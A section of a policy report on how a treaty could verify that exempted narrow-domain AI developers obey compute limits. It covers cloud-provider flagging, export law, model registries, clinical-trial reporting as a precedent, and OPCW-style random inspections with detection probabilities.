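| Violations caught | Legitimate runs flagged | False alarms | True alarms | Flags per violation found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 400 | 9.5 | 43 |
| 99% | 2% | 400 | 9.9 | 41 |
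| 95% | 5% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 106 |
| 95% | 0.2% | 40 | 9.5 | 5 |

Violations are so rare that improving detection barely helps, but reducing false alarms helps a great deal. Heim and colleagues warned that an error rate of 5% might be too high in practice, since reporting a legitimate customer to a regulator has consequences.

The total number of flags would be almost no help either, because the number of false alarms would vary by about 20 from year to year by chance. A year with ten violations would look much like a year with none.

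The treaty body should therefore question a flagged developer before visiting it, and certainly before the cloud provider cuts off its chips. Heim and colleagues compare this to a bank that asks a customer to explain an unusual payment. The treaty body might ask for the name of the developer's base model, a description of its data and a few pages of training logs. If the answers cleared 90% of the innocent developers, and about 95% of the guilty were exposed or failed to satisfy inspectors, 49 cases would remain, nine of them real violations. Inspectors could visit 49 sites, but visiting 400, at two days each, would occupy about four people for a year and inconvenience many biologists.

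The second check has to use different evidence from the first. Repeating a measurement reduces errors from random noise, which is how Kimpson and colleagues cut their false-alarm rate from 1% over five minutes to about 0.1% over a whole day. But repetition does not prevent a protein model that resembles a chatbot from being mistaken for one, because the resemblance persists.

### Customer checks in American law

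In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models. The proposal carried out part of President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. The identity checks were also based on an order from Trump's first term, so the department could in principle still finalize them. They would not have covered an American startup renting from an American provider. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the scheme to American customers developing frontier AI.

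Since then, Congress and the department have focused on Chinese companies that rent chips they cannot buy. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that cloud companies have worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that renting out computing is not an export. Export law therefore let a Chinese firm use advanced chips in a foreign data centre even if it could not have imported them. The Office of Senator McCormick (2025) argued that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau had no authority to require a licence for such use.

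The Remote Access Security Act would give the department that authority where remote use of a controlled item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026) reports that the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Senate has not passed it. The law firm Freshfields thought it might become law as part of the annual defence bill. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach three chip measures to that bill, but Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* does not list the Remote Access Security Act among them.

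The Cloud Security Act, a weaker bill from June 2026, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Voluntary reporting is a poor basis for verification because a provider that reports a customer loses that customer's business, while keeping quiet does it no harm.

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the US Commerce Department's interim rule of 16 November as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Since 19 November, companies have needed a licence for certain shipments of chips to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to firms headquartered in China and some other countries. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to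 China*, adds that a data centre may need a licence to start serving such firms even with chips it already has. Nvidia has also told buyers that it will not sell to anyone who rents more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

To comply with the November rule, overseas data centres must know who their customers are, where they are headquartered and how much computing they use. A treaty would need the same information. But the rule depends on a customer's nationality and computing use, so a Chinese protein laboratory could trigger it as easily as a Chinese chatbot company. A treaty led by the United States and China would also require Alibaba and Tencent to report their customers on the same terms as Amazon and Microsoft, which no American export law can do.

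### The privacy objection

Drug companies have good commercial reasons to resist cloud reporting, even though the provider never opens their files. If a company's use of chips rises tenfold a month after it buys a data set on a particular disease, a competitor who saw the figures could guess what it was working on. The provider may also be related to a competitor. Alphabet, for example, owns both Google and the drug-discovery firm Isomorphic Labs. Detailed measurements could reveal more than how heavily a company uses its chips. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and parameters of models, and to reconstruct users' text.

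Providers already hold most of this information because they need it to send invoices and keep their machines running. They share some of it with fraud-prevention firms and, when the law compels them, with governments. This only weakly answers the objection, because a drug company chose its provider and signed a contract with it but did not choose the treaty body.

Rahman and Tajdari offer a better option, a classifier that uses readings such as temperature and power and does not need access to a customer's data, model or code. Sampling speed also matters, because finer recordings might leak more information. Rahman and Tajdari took one reading a second, while Gargiulo and Kulp took ten million. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their classifier worked almost as well with 1/256 as many samples, so regulators would not need the most intrusive version.

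Heim and colleagues suggest that providers give regulators high-level figures on request and withhold detailed records unless an investigation requires them. For an exempted developer, a quarterly report might contain a customer number, a broad range of chip-hours, and whether the rental matched a declaration. A competitor who obtained the report would learn little. They also hope that secure areas on chips, which let software run without the provider seeing it, could one day allow a customer to prove a fact about its training data without showing the data. This would come closest to a test of narrowness, but it needs further development.

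For now, the readings that keep a company's research private can't show whether its model is narrow, so the treaty body has to ask the developer if it wants to know.

### Runs that no provider reports

Lilly and Roche own large clusters, and a company that owns its chips has no provider to report it. Heim and colleagues would apply cloud providers' duties to companies that supply their own computing, but the records would then come from the organisation under suspicion, which could alter them. Rahman and Tajdari concede that their method would work against a hardware owner only if the chips protected their readings from tampering and signed them, so that no one could substitute readings from an innocent job.

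Customers can also divide their work among several providers, so that each sees only a modest job. Heim and colleagues call for providers to report in a standard form so that regulators can combine the reports. The accuracy of the total depends on identity checks, because a customer who uses a different name with each provider appears as several small customers. Resellers, who rent chips from one company and let them to another, further separate the chips' owner from the person using them. Scher and Thiergart conclude that a treaty might have to monitor even fairly small data centres, because a single run can span distant sites.

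A provider in a country outside the treaty does not have to report under it, and each tightening of the rules gives customers another reason to move there. Treaty members have some leverage through the supply of chips, because they could make sales depend on whether a data centre reports its customers. The November rule already makes certain sales depend on whom a foreign data centre serves. This approach would work only for new chips and only while members control most of the supply. Buyers can also be hard to trace, because a billing address does not show where the chips went. NDTV Profit cites a JPMorgan finding that the share of Nvidia's revenue billed to addresses in Singapore rose from 8% to 22% in the years after American export controls began.

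Cloud providers' reports would miss the smallest jobs even if every provider were honest. For $500, a startup could rent enough H100 time to perform about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, which is enough to fine-tune a modest open-weight language model but far below any threshold in the draft treaty. The provider would have a record of the payment but no reason to examine it. The invoice would also not identify the base model the startup had downloaded, which is the most important ingredient.

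## Registration of models

A register entry stays with a model for as long as anyone uses it, whereas a declaration covers a site, a training run or a period. If a drug company retrains its protein model, sells it or connects it to another model, the entry should show that. Registration could also cover developers too small to have to report their training runs. For example, the treaty body could require a startup that fine-tunes a downloaded model for $500 to name the model it started from.

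*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed published proposal. It recommends that each government run its own register of frontier models, with shared standards so that a company can file the same information in several countries. Developers would register a model before giving the public access to it. They would not need a licence or have to meet a safety standard, but the government could fine a developer a percentage of its turnover for failing to register.

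McKernon and colleagues propose a register that would cover models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP and a few other unusually large models. The threshold would be 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on data from risky fields, including biological sequences and the effects of chemicals on people. ESM3 and Evo 2 would exceed that threshold. They wanted to keep thousands of low-risk models off the register, but most exempted developers build such models. A treaty register would therefore have to be much larger, with shorter entries for most models.

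### What an entry would contain

The table shows what the drug company might enter for its fine-tuned language model. Most of the fields follow the list McKernon and colleagues recommend. The base model and the fingerprint are additions, and they matter more here because many small developers start from someone else's model.

| Field | The company's entry | How inspectors could use it |
|---|---|---|
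| Developer | Legal name, address, a named contact | To know whom to question |
| Field of use | Chemistry | To choose test questions from other fields |
| Base model | Register number of the open-weight model | To see what abilities the company started with |
| Data types | Text, from laboratory reports and published papers | To compare with the files on the company's disks |
| Training FLOP | 2 × 10^22 by the company, 3 × 10^24 inherited | To compare with declared runs and cloud bills |
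| Test results | Scores outside chemistry, before and after fine-tuning | To repeat the tests and look for gains |
| Fingerprint | A 64-character code | To check that the model in use is the registered one |

The company has to report both the total training FLOPs and the FLOPs it used for its own training. Its own training is less than 1% of the total, so the total alone would hide what the company did. If it reported only its own training, a general-purpose model would look like a small chemistry project.

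The fingerprint is a code computed from the whole file of parameters by a standard program called a cryptographic hash function. The same file always produces the same code, and changing one parameter produces a completely different one. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the parameters, so the company reveals no secrets by filing it. An inspector can run the same program on the model the chemists are using and compare the result with the filed code within minutes.

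If the codes match, the inspector has the registered file. If they differ, something has changed, but the cause could be months of secret training or a harmless conversion to a smaller number format. Altering a single parameter would also change the code, so a developer could pass off a copied model as new. To show that one model descends from another, inspectors would need both files. Fine-tuning usually changes each parameter only slightly, so the two models' parameters remain very similar. Developers should therefore keep a copy of every registered version. Comparing parameters would not identify a distilled model, because it never contains the large model's parameters.

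### Registers that already exist

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice that the regulator issues every two months, counts 1,245 generative AI services that had completed the national filing by 31 October. Another 955 applications, which use a model that someone else has filed, had registered with local authorities. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out that these figures do not count models or companies. The rules apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and officials are largely concerned with what those services generate. A protein model that only a company's chemists use would not appear in either count.

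Chinese applications must display the name and filing number of the model they use, which makes the base model public. A treaty body could copy that rule. The register is less useful for tracking a model over time. In September and October, 133 services joined, but the filed information changed for only one service. Companies update chatbots much more often than that, so most new training evidently does not change the filing.

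The European Union's register is for high-risk uses of AI, such as in schools, law enforcement and worker management. Each entry describes a system and its use, so several entries could involve the same model. According to *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (Henning, 2026), the European Commission now expects to open the register in the second half of 2027, although the separate legal duty to register may have applied since August 2026.

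A treaty would have to settle whether developers that claim an exemption must register, and the EU has decided that they must. The EU AI Act's *Article 71* requires the database to include systems whose providers have concluded that they are not high-risk. In November 2025 the Commission proposed removing that duty, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Union* records. Governments and the European Parliament restored it in their provisional deal, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. They were right, because regulators cannot review exemption claims they have never seen. A treaty should likewise require any developer that claims the domain exemption to register.

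The treaty's registry would also need to cover existing models. The EU's main high-risk rules now start in December 2027, and systems already on the market by then are exempt unless someone significantly modifies them. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), European Parliament member Sergey Lagodinsky warns that this gives companies a reason to release their riskiest systems early. A treaty that left out existing models would encourage developers to finish as much training as possible before it took effect.

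New York opened its register on 10 November 2026 and wants large frontier developers to sign up by 1 January 2027, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They renew their statement every two years or when their ownership changes, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026), so each entry covers a company rather than a single model. Other parts of the law apply to individual models. The operations count includes later fine-tuning, and developers must publish a new report when they deploy a substantially modified version, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

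New York's RAISE Act covers only models with broad training data and general output that people can adapt to a range of tasks, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, so it excludes protein models of any size. Accredited universities are exempt for academic research. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, written before the final amendments, adds that universities lose the exemption if they transfer the intellectual property to a company. Whether or not that condition survived, a treaty should include something like it, because a university's model can quickly become a startup's product.

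None of the three registers would list either of the drug company's models.

### Which changes need a new entry

Developers often change their models. GPT-3 was a group of eight models when OpenAI published it, and McKernon and colleagues count at least fifty under that name by 2024. They propose that related models share one entry, much as the US Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer register different strengths of the same tablet together. The entry would describe the most capable version in full and list the others by name. Developers would confirm or correct it twice a year. They would file a complete new submission if a version exceeded the previous best by 20% in parameters, training data or total FLOP, or after two or three years even if none did.

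The 20% rule works badly for fine-tuning. If the drug company's base model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, 20% is 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The company could fine-tune the model on its whole cluster for a week, using six times as much compute as MIRI's draft allows for post-training, without having to file a new submission. If the register compared each version only with the previous one, a developer could also double training compute by increasing it 19% four times, without reaching the 20% limit.

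Measuring the 20% against the developer's own training compute would close that gap, but the rule would then cover very small training runs. A student who fine-tuned a model for an hour on Monday and another hour on Tuesday would have doubled that compute. The rule therefore needs a minimum amount of compute, and it should count all compute added since the model's last full entry. MIRI's reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP would be a reasonable minimum.

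A FLOP rule cannot detect a change that uses little compute but adds many abilities. For those, the treaty body would need to list the kinds of change that matter. One possible set of rules is:

| Change | What the developer files |
|---|---|
| Retraining on more data of the same type | Nothing until the next half-yearly update |
| Compressing the model or changing its number format | A new fingerprint |
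| At least 10^22 FLOP and 20% more of its own training since the last full entry | A full new entry |
| Starting from a different base model | A full new entry, with tests |
| Adding a new type of data, such as text or code | A full new entry, with tests |
| Joining the model to a language model | A full new entry naming both models, with tests |
| Selling the model or publishing its parameters | An update before the sale or release |

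If the drug company retrained its protein model from scratch every day for a year, using the same amount of compute each time, it would need one entry and two updates instead of 365 registrations. If it connected the protein model to its language model that autumn, joining them would take too little training to pass any compute threshold, but the new entry would name a general-purpose model as one of the two parents. Inspectors would then know that they could no longer treat the protein model's narrowness as evidence about the system that the chemists use.

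The rules are harder to apply to the language model. Each month the company adds new laboratory reports, which are the same type of data and need no new entry. But "text" is too broad a category, since it also covers programming manuals and court judgments. If the company described the subject more precisely, it would have to decide whether a chemistry paper with a long computer script in its appendix counts as chemistry or code. Reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards a model for correct answers, may improve the model's general reasoning without adding any documents. The treaty should therefore treat a new training method like a new type of data. For any model that reads or writes language, it should also require the developer to repeat the tests outside the model's field before every half-yearly update and report any clear gain.

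A developer would still decide for itself whether it had made a change that counted. Inspectors could check that decision later by comparing versions of the model, if the developer had kept them.

### Models that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's parameters, the register still shows who made the model but not who is changing it. Suppose a university registers a protein model correctly and puts it online. A startup downloads it, connects it to a language model and registers nothing. The university's entry remains accurate, but its fingerprint doesn't help find the startup's version, because the new file has a different one. If the startup is in a member state, it has broken the rules. If it is elsewhere, it has no duty to register.

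Nobody can recall the copies of a model once its parameters are public, so McKernon and colleagues expect governments to demand stronger evidence of safety before an open release. A treaty body would therefore require the developer to update the registration before publishing the parameters, and would use the brief fine-tuning test to see what others could turn the model into. The same deadline would give biologists time to check a narrow model for dangerous uses.

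The treaty body could also make unregistered models harder to use. McKernon and colleagues would require businesses that use a frontier model to check that its developer has registered it. Websites that host open models could ask for a registration number before accepting a file, and cloud providers could ask for one before running a large job. These last two checks would not stop people from sending each other the file directly, but they would catch developers who had forgotten to register.

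Most of the open-weight language models that small laboratories use are already public, and their makers may have no interest in registering them. The treaty body could register these models itself. It would download the most popular ones, compute their fingerprints, run the tests once and publish a list of numbers. The drug company would then choose its base model from the list. A few hundred entries would probably cover most of the fine-tuning that exempted developers do.

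### How well sponsors report clinical trials

Drug companies and universities already have to keep a public register of clinical trials up to date. An American law of 2007 requires sponsors, the organisations responsible for trials, to register most trials of drugs and medical devices on ClinicalTrials.gov and to post the results within a year of collecting the last of the main data. Regulations that took effect in 2017 clarified which trials the law covers and let the FDA fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day.

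The best measurement of compliance is DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre's *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (The Lancet, 2020). They downloaded the records of all 316,342 registered trials on 16 September 2019. They removed trials that the law did not cover, whose results were not yet due or that had permission to delay, which left 4,209. For each one, they calculated the deadline from the dates the sponsor had entered and checked when the sponsor submitted results.

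| Results submitted | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal year | 1,722 | 41% |
| Late | 964 | 23% |
| Not at all | 1,523 | 36% |

Industry sponsors reported 50% of their trials on time and other sponsors 34%, according to Fierce Biotech. The US government reported 31% of its own trials on time. The sponsor's experience made a larger difference. After adjusting for other factors, DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of reporting on time were about 12 times higher for sponsors with the most registered trials than for those with the fewest. For example, if an inexperienced sponsor had a 10% chance of reporting on time, a similar but very experienced one would have a 57% chance. However, among sponsors that missed the deadline, companies were more likely than universities never to report.

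The researchers blamed a lack of enforcement. They estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines, but they could not find any. The share of trials reported on time had stopped improving in July 2018.

Newer figures are slightly better for the United States. A 2026 FDA review found that 29.6% of covered trials had no results (BioSpace, *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*). In March the agency sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials (Gottfried 2026, *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors*), and in October it sent formal noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*). In Europe, sponsors post results by the legal deadline for only 48% of trials (Pkhakadze 2026, *Key Finding*). The Oxford group found a rate of 49.5% in 2018, though the two studies may have counted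 differently.

A legal duty to report clinical trial results helps. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* covers trials of one group of diabetes drugs. Sponsors had posted results for 110 of the 124 completed trials that the law covered, and for 177 of the 687 other completed trials. According to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*, thirty leading British universities had 1,468 completed trials without results on the American register in October 2020. American law required results for four of those trials.

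Trial registration may be a closer comparison to model registration than the reporting of trial results, because results are harder to prepare than a model entry. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials that ended between 2014 and 2017 at seven large universities. Researchers registered 64% of them before the trials began and registered the rest late or not at all.

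If 4,000 exempted developers were as punctual as the non-industry sponsors in the Lancet study, about 2,600 would be late. Inspectors could not sensibly treat lateness on that scale as a sign of cheating. The Lancet figures also cover only registered trials, so they measure how well sponsors keep up their entries, not how many trials were never registered. A laboratory that wanted to hide a language model would not register it.

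American law holds the sponsor of a clinical trial to its registry entry, even if the entry is out of date. DeVito and colleagues praise this rule because a sponsor cannot escape a deadline by keeping poor records. A model register should work the same way. If a model is registered as trained only on protein sequences and inspectors find a version trained on text, the developer should have to answer for the difference, whatever it meant to file.

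### Small groups and the value of lineage

Small academic groups have the least time to keep an entry up to date, and usually nobody is assigned to do it. In a 2018 survey cited in *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, only 43% of American academic organisations had a policy on registering clinical trials. The researchers who train a model may also leave within a few years, while the model stays in use. The university should therefore be responsible for the entry, and one office should send reminders and file the half-yearly updates for every laboratory. The University of Oxford has published similar advice for clinical trials, which recommends dedicated staff and a senior "transparency officer" to help researchers report on time.

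The register could easily handle the number of entries. If 4,000 developers had five models each, it would hold 20,000 entries, whereas ClinicalTrials.gov had more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. The work for each laboratory matters more. If a model was trained from scratch only on measurements, the treaty body can presume it is narrow, and it could have a short entry listing the developer, field, data type, FLOP range and a fingerprint. A graduate student could complete that in an hour. Models that read or write language, or that start from one that does, would need a full entry with test results and two FLOP figures.

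In return, the treaty body could trace a model's descendants. If researchers discovered that the protein model ESM-2 made it easier to design a toxin, the treaty body could use the register to find everyone who had to be told. Epoch AI identified 58 of ESM-2's descendants, but it could find them only through published papers. The register would also include the descendants that drug companies never publish.

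A short registry entry seems well worth an hour of a student's time. The case for a full entry is weaker when a small group fine-tunes a popular language model, because the entry takes longer and the model's general abilities are already available to everyone. The treaty body could ask such a group for only the base model's registration number, the fine-tuning data and the FLOP used in fine-tuning, and could itself test a random sample of these models.

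## Spot inspections

A spot inspection lets the treaty body check a site directly, rather than rely only on declarations and register entries written by developers and bills written by cloud companies. The treaty body picks sites at random or by risk and visits them at short notice. These visits are routine and imply no suspicion, so a university can receive one without embarrassment.

A challenge inspection begins when one state tells the treaty body that another is breaking the agreement at a particular place and demands a visit. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can name any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. It may get only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the visit only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

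No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever demanded a challenge inspection. The OPCW's report on 2024 (OPCW, 2025) records another year without a request, although its inspectors still train for one. A government that demands an inspection may have to reveal what its intelligence agencies know, and it looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. Few governments would take those risks over a university group with eight chips. Routine visits would therefore have to do nearly all the checking of exempted developers. But they cover only declared sites, so inspectors would still need a challenge inspection to enter an undeclared building.

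### How chemical inspectors choose a plant

The chemical plants most like exempted AI developers are the "other" facilities that make ordinary organic chemicals. At the end of 2024, 4,441 of them in 80 countries were large enough to inspect. The table uses OPCW figures to compare them with plants that handle chemicals on the Chemical Weapons Convention's three schedules.

| Type of plant | Open to inspection | Visited in 2024 | Share | Inspector-days per visit |
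|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 10 |
| Other | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 8 |

At the 2024 rate, an ordinary plant would wait 32 years on average between visits. The convention requires at least 120 hours' notice for these plants and limits a visit to 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. The inspectors check that the plant's work matches its declaration, and above all that it isn't making a Schedule 1 chemical. A UK government guide (2016) takes managers of British plants through every phase, from the first notification to the follow-up, and includes the form on which inspectors record their preliminary findings. A university laboratory would need a similar guide.

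The convention requires the OPCW to choose ordinary plants for inspection at random, weighted by fair geographical spread and by what it knows about each site (Sengupta 2018). At first the OPCW picked a country at random, with equal odds for each, and then picked a plant at random within it. A country's only plant was therefore 500 times as likely to be inspected as any one plant in a country with 500. By the end of 2007, after almost eight years, inspectors had visited 521 of more than 4,560 sites.

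The OPCW changed its method in 2008 and again in 2012. Gulay and Forman (2015), in *Data Analytics and the CWC*, describe the current version:

1. A computer gives each plant a relevance score, N^1.5 × M × G × P × A. N is the number of units on the site that make organic chemicals, M reflects the volume of output, G the kind of product, P whether the products contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, and A any previous inspection. Because of the exponent, a site with four units scores eight times as high as a site with one.
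2. Plants that inspectors have never visited go into three pools, with the most relevant in pool A. Plants they have visited go into a fourth.
3. The OPCW sets aside a fifth of the year's visits for the fourth pool.
4. It draws 85% of the remaining visits from pool A, 10% from pool B and 5% from pool C.

The 85% came from simulations that the OPCW (2011) ran before it adopted the method. In 2015, it reserved 34 of its 169 visits for repeat inspections, so about 115 of the remaining 135 went to pool A and only seven to pool C. The OPCW (2023) later reported that roughly 70% of all visits still came from pool A, and that a plant's score did not significantly affect its chances within the pool. This is useful because a manager who knows the formula still can't predict a visit.

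The convention also caps annual visits to Schedule 3 and ordinary plants in any one country at three plus 5% of its declared sites, up to 20. An AI treaty that copied this cap would make inspections least likely in the countries with the most developers. If the United States had 1,000 exempted developers, each would have at most a 2% chance of a visit in a given year, however suspicious its record.

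### What the visits find

The OPCW's 200 industry inspections in 2024 found no sign of a weapons programme. Inspectors recorded no "uncertainties", the OPCW's term for doubts about compliance that they could not resolve. They found issues that needed further attention in 11 visits and asked for fuller declarations after 108. Three visits went to plants that were on the list only because of mistakes in their declarations. In Britain, inspectors visited three ordinary plants in 2025, took samples at one and left no issue unresolved, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero.

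The OPCW's visits mostly improve the paperwork, which is useful because the selection method depends on it. They are weaker evidence that nobody is cheating. Suppose the OPCW had chosen the 137 ordinary plants it inspected at random, and that no visit could miss a violation. If ten of the 4,441 plants were making weapons, the inspectors would still have a 73% chance of missing all ten. If 95 were, the chance of missing them all would be about 5%. A year with no violations found is therefore good evidence against widespread cheating but weak evidence against cheating by a handful of plants.

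Inspectors can also find something and get no explanation. A special decision gives the OPCW full access to two sites of Syria's Scientific Studies and Research Centre. In November 2018, inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at one of them. When they returned for the eleventh round of inspections in November 2024, a few weeks before the government fell, they still didn't have the information they needed to resolve the issue. A treaty body that finds an unexplained language model on a laboratory's disks could be in the same position. The treaty should therefore set a deadline for explanations and consequences for missing it.

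Inspectors also have to be able to travel. The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections every year from 2015 to 2019, but during the pandemic it carried out only 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, and it has not yet returned to 241. In *Agenda Item 13* (2025), the Indian delegation to the OPCW noted that the budget allowed for 210 in 2026 and pressed for 241 in 2027.

### The odds of finding a violator

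Suppose that 3,000 exempted developers have enough computing power to be worth a visit, and that some of them are breaking the rules. Let N be the number of developers, m the number of violators and n the number of visits in a year. If the treaty body draws its visits at random, and a visit to a violator always exposes it, the chance of finding at least one violator is

P = 1 − C(N − m, n) / C(N, n)

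where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. C(N, n) counts every list of visits the treaty body could draw, and C(N − m, n) counts the lists with no violator on them.

With 3,000 developers, 100 visits a year and one violator, the chance P of visiting the violator in a given year is 100/3,000, or 3.3%. If inspectors draw a new sample each year, the chance of visiting it at least once in ten years is 1 − (2,900/3,000)^10, or about 29%. If they never visited a developer twice, they would cover 1,000 developers in ten years and the chance would be 33%. But every developer would then know after its first visit that it would not be inspected again, which is presumably why the OPCW keeps a fifth of its visits for repeat inspections.

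| Violators | Visits a year | Chance of finding at least one in a year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3.3% | 29% |
| 1 | 300 | 10% | 65% |
| 10 | 100 | 29% | 97% |
| 30 | 100 | 64% | Over 99.9% |

The lower rows give the chance of catching at least one violator, but each violator still faces only a 3.3% chance of a visit in a given year. If a company cared only about money and expected to gain $10 million from a secret model, one year's risk of a random visit would deter it only if the penalty were more than $300 million.

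Assuming that a visit always exposes a violation is also optimistic. If inspectors recognise a violation only half the time, the chance of catching a single violator falls to 1.7% a year and about 15% over ten years. Doubling the detection rate would raise that chance as much as doubling the number of visits.

### Weighting the visits by risk

The treaty body can do much better if it has some idea where to look. Suppose it puts 300 developers into a high-risk pool, perhaps the owners of clusters that could reach 10^24 FLOP within a few months and smaller groups that do unusually heavy fine-tuning of language models. It makes 85 of its 100 visits to this pool and 15 to the other 2,700 developers.

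| Where the violator is | Purely random visits | Weighted visits, one year | Weighted visits, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk pool | 3.3% | 28% | 96% |
| Everyone else | 3.3% | 0.6% | 5% |

A violator in the high-risk pool is more than eight times as likely to receive a visit as it would be under random selection, and a violator outside the pool is one-sixth as likely. The weighting raises the overall chance of finding a violator as long as the violator is more than 10% likely to be in the pool, which contains 10% of all developers. If inspectors correctly place violators in the pool four times out of five, the annual chance of finding a lone violator is about 23%. If they are right only half the time, the chance is 14%, still more than four times the chance from random visits.

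A risk score for AI developers could multiply a developer's computing power, in H100-equivalents, by factors for whether its models read or write language, how general the base model is, whether cloud bills match declarations, and how long it has been since the last visit. Most of these facts come from the developer, and a firm that understated its computing power would put itself in the low-risk pool, so the treaty body should get as many of the inputs as it can from chip manufacturers and cloud companies. Cheating developers would also learn how to appear low-risk. The 15 visits to low-risk developers would catch few of them, but without those visits, low-risk developers would have little reason to keep their records in order.

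### A visit to the drug company

An AI developer can delete a file in seconds, so much of the evidence has to exist somewhere else before the company learns of the visit. A chemical plant, by contrast, would struggle to remove all the residues from its pipes and waste tanks in five days, so an inspector can swab for them. The register already holds fingerprints of the AI company's models. A treaty could also require developers to fingerprint their training records, meaning the logs, code, data references and saved model copies that show how they trained a model, and to file those fingerprints as each run ends. The treaty body would then be able to tell if the company had changed a record afterwards.

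Inspectors at the fictional drug company would first choose a week at random and compare the scheduling log with the electricity meter readings and the company's declarations. The cluster supplies 168,000 chip-hours a week, and the inspectors would ask first about any large block of unexplained hours.

Inspectors would then choose a training run, instead of letting the company suggest one. The log of a real run records the time, the settings and the model's error at each step. The error usually falls quickly at first and then slowly. Each saved copy of the model, when tested, should produce about the error that the log gives for that step, so anyone who faked a log would also have to produce a matching series of models.

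The detection formula also applies to training data. Suppose the company declares that it fine-tuned its language model only on chemistry, but 1% of the documents are programming manuals. An inspector who reads 300 documents at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one manual. If the share were 0.1%, the inspector would need about 3,000 documents for the same chance, and software would have to do the first sorting. The inspector must draw the sample, and the data file must match the fingerprint the company filed. Whether a small share of outside material matters is a separate judgement.

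Inspectors could finish by testing the saved models on tasks outside chemistry and interviewing staff separately. Baker and colleagues rate interviews and whistleblower programmes as the simplest of their six approaches and the closest to being ready, because neither needs new technology. They are unsure how well either works, since that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A secret training run at a large drug company would probably involve engineers, a data team and whoever manages the cluster. In a university group of four, one doctoral student could do it without the other three knowing.

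Most small laboratories would fail such an inspection today because of poor record-keeping. Researchers delete saved copies to free up disk space, and when a student leaves, there may be nobody left who understands the code. Small models are easy to store. A full saved state takes about 12 bytes per parameter, so 100 copies of a billion-parameter protein model need about 1.2 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. A group that fine-tunes a much larger language model by adding a small set of extra parameters needs to save only those. Inspectors should respond to a first missing log with advice, much as the OPCW does with a declaration that lacks detail.

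### Repeating part of a run

Complete records can still be false, so inspectors can check them by repeating part of the training. They take a saved copy of the model, the code and the data used next, and continue the training on a computer they trust. If the result matches the next saved copy, the records accurately describe the training between the two copies. The match is seldom exact, because rounding errors depend on the order in which chips add numbers, so inspectors must allow a margin of error.

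The formula also gives the number of segments to repeat. Suppose the company's saved copies divide a run into 100 segments and the company has falsified ten. Inspectors who repeat five segments chosen at random have a 42% chance of picking at least one falsified segment. Repeating 20 raises the chance to 90%.

For a protein model trained with 10^22 FLOP, 20 segments amount to 2 × 10^21 FLOP. The company's own cluster could do that computation in 34 minutes, but the inspectors have reason to distrust it. A server with eight H100s that they brought themselves would need almost three days at the speed assumed throughout, while an ordinary chemical inspection lasts one day. The inspectors would therefore have to leave the server behind under seal or take away a sealed copy of the records.

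A small laboratory's training is much easier to check. The same server can complete a fine-tuning run of 10^20 FLOP in about three and a half hours, so inspectors could repeat the whole run the same day and would not need to choose segments.

A successful rerun confirms that the declared code and data produced the declared model. It doesn't show whether the model is narrow or whether the laboratory trained another one. Baker and colleagues also write that researchers still need tests that detect code and data designed to pass a partial rerun while hiding something, and that states need clusters that both sides have checked and can guard together. Their paper doesn't cover small users, so it describes no procedure for a university department.

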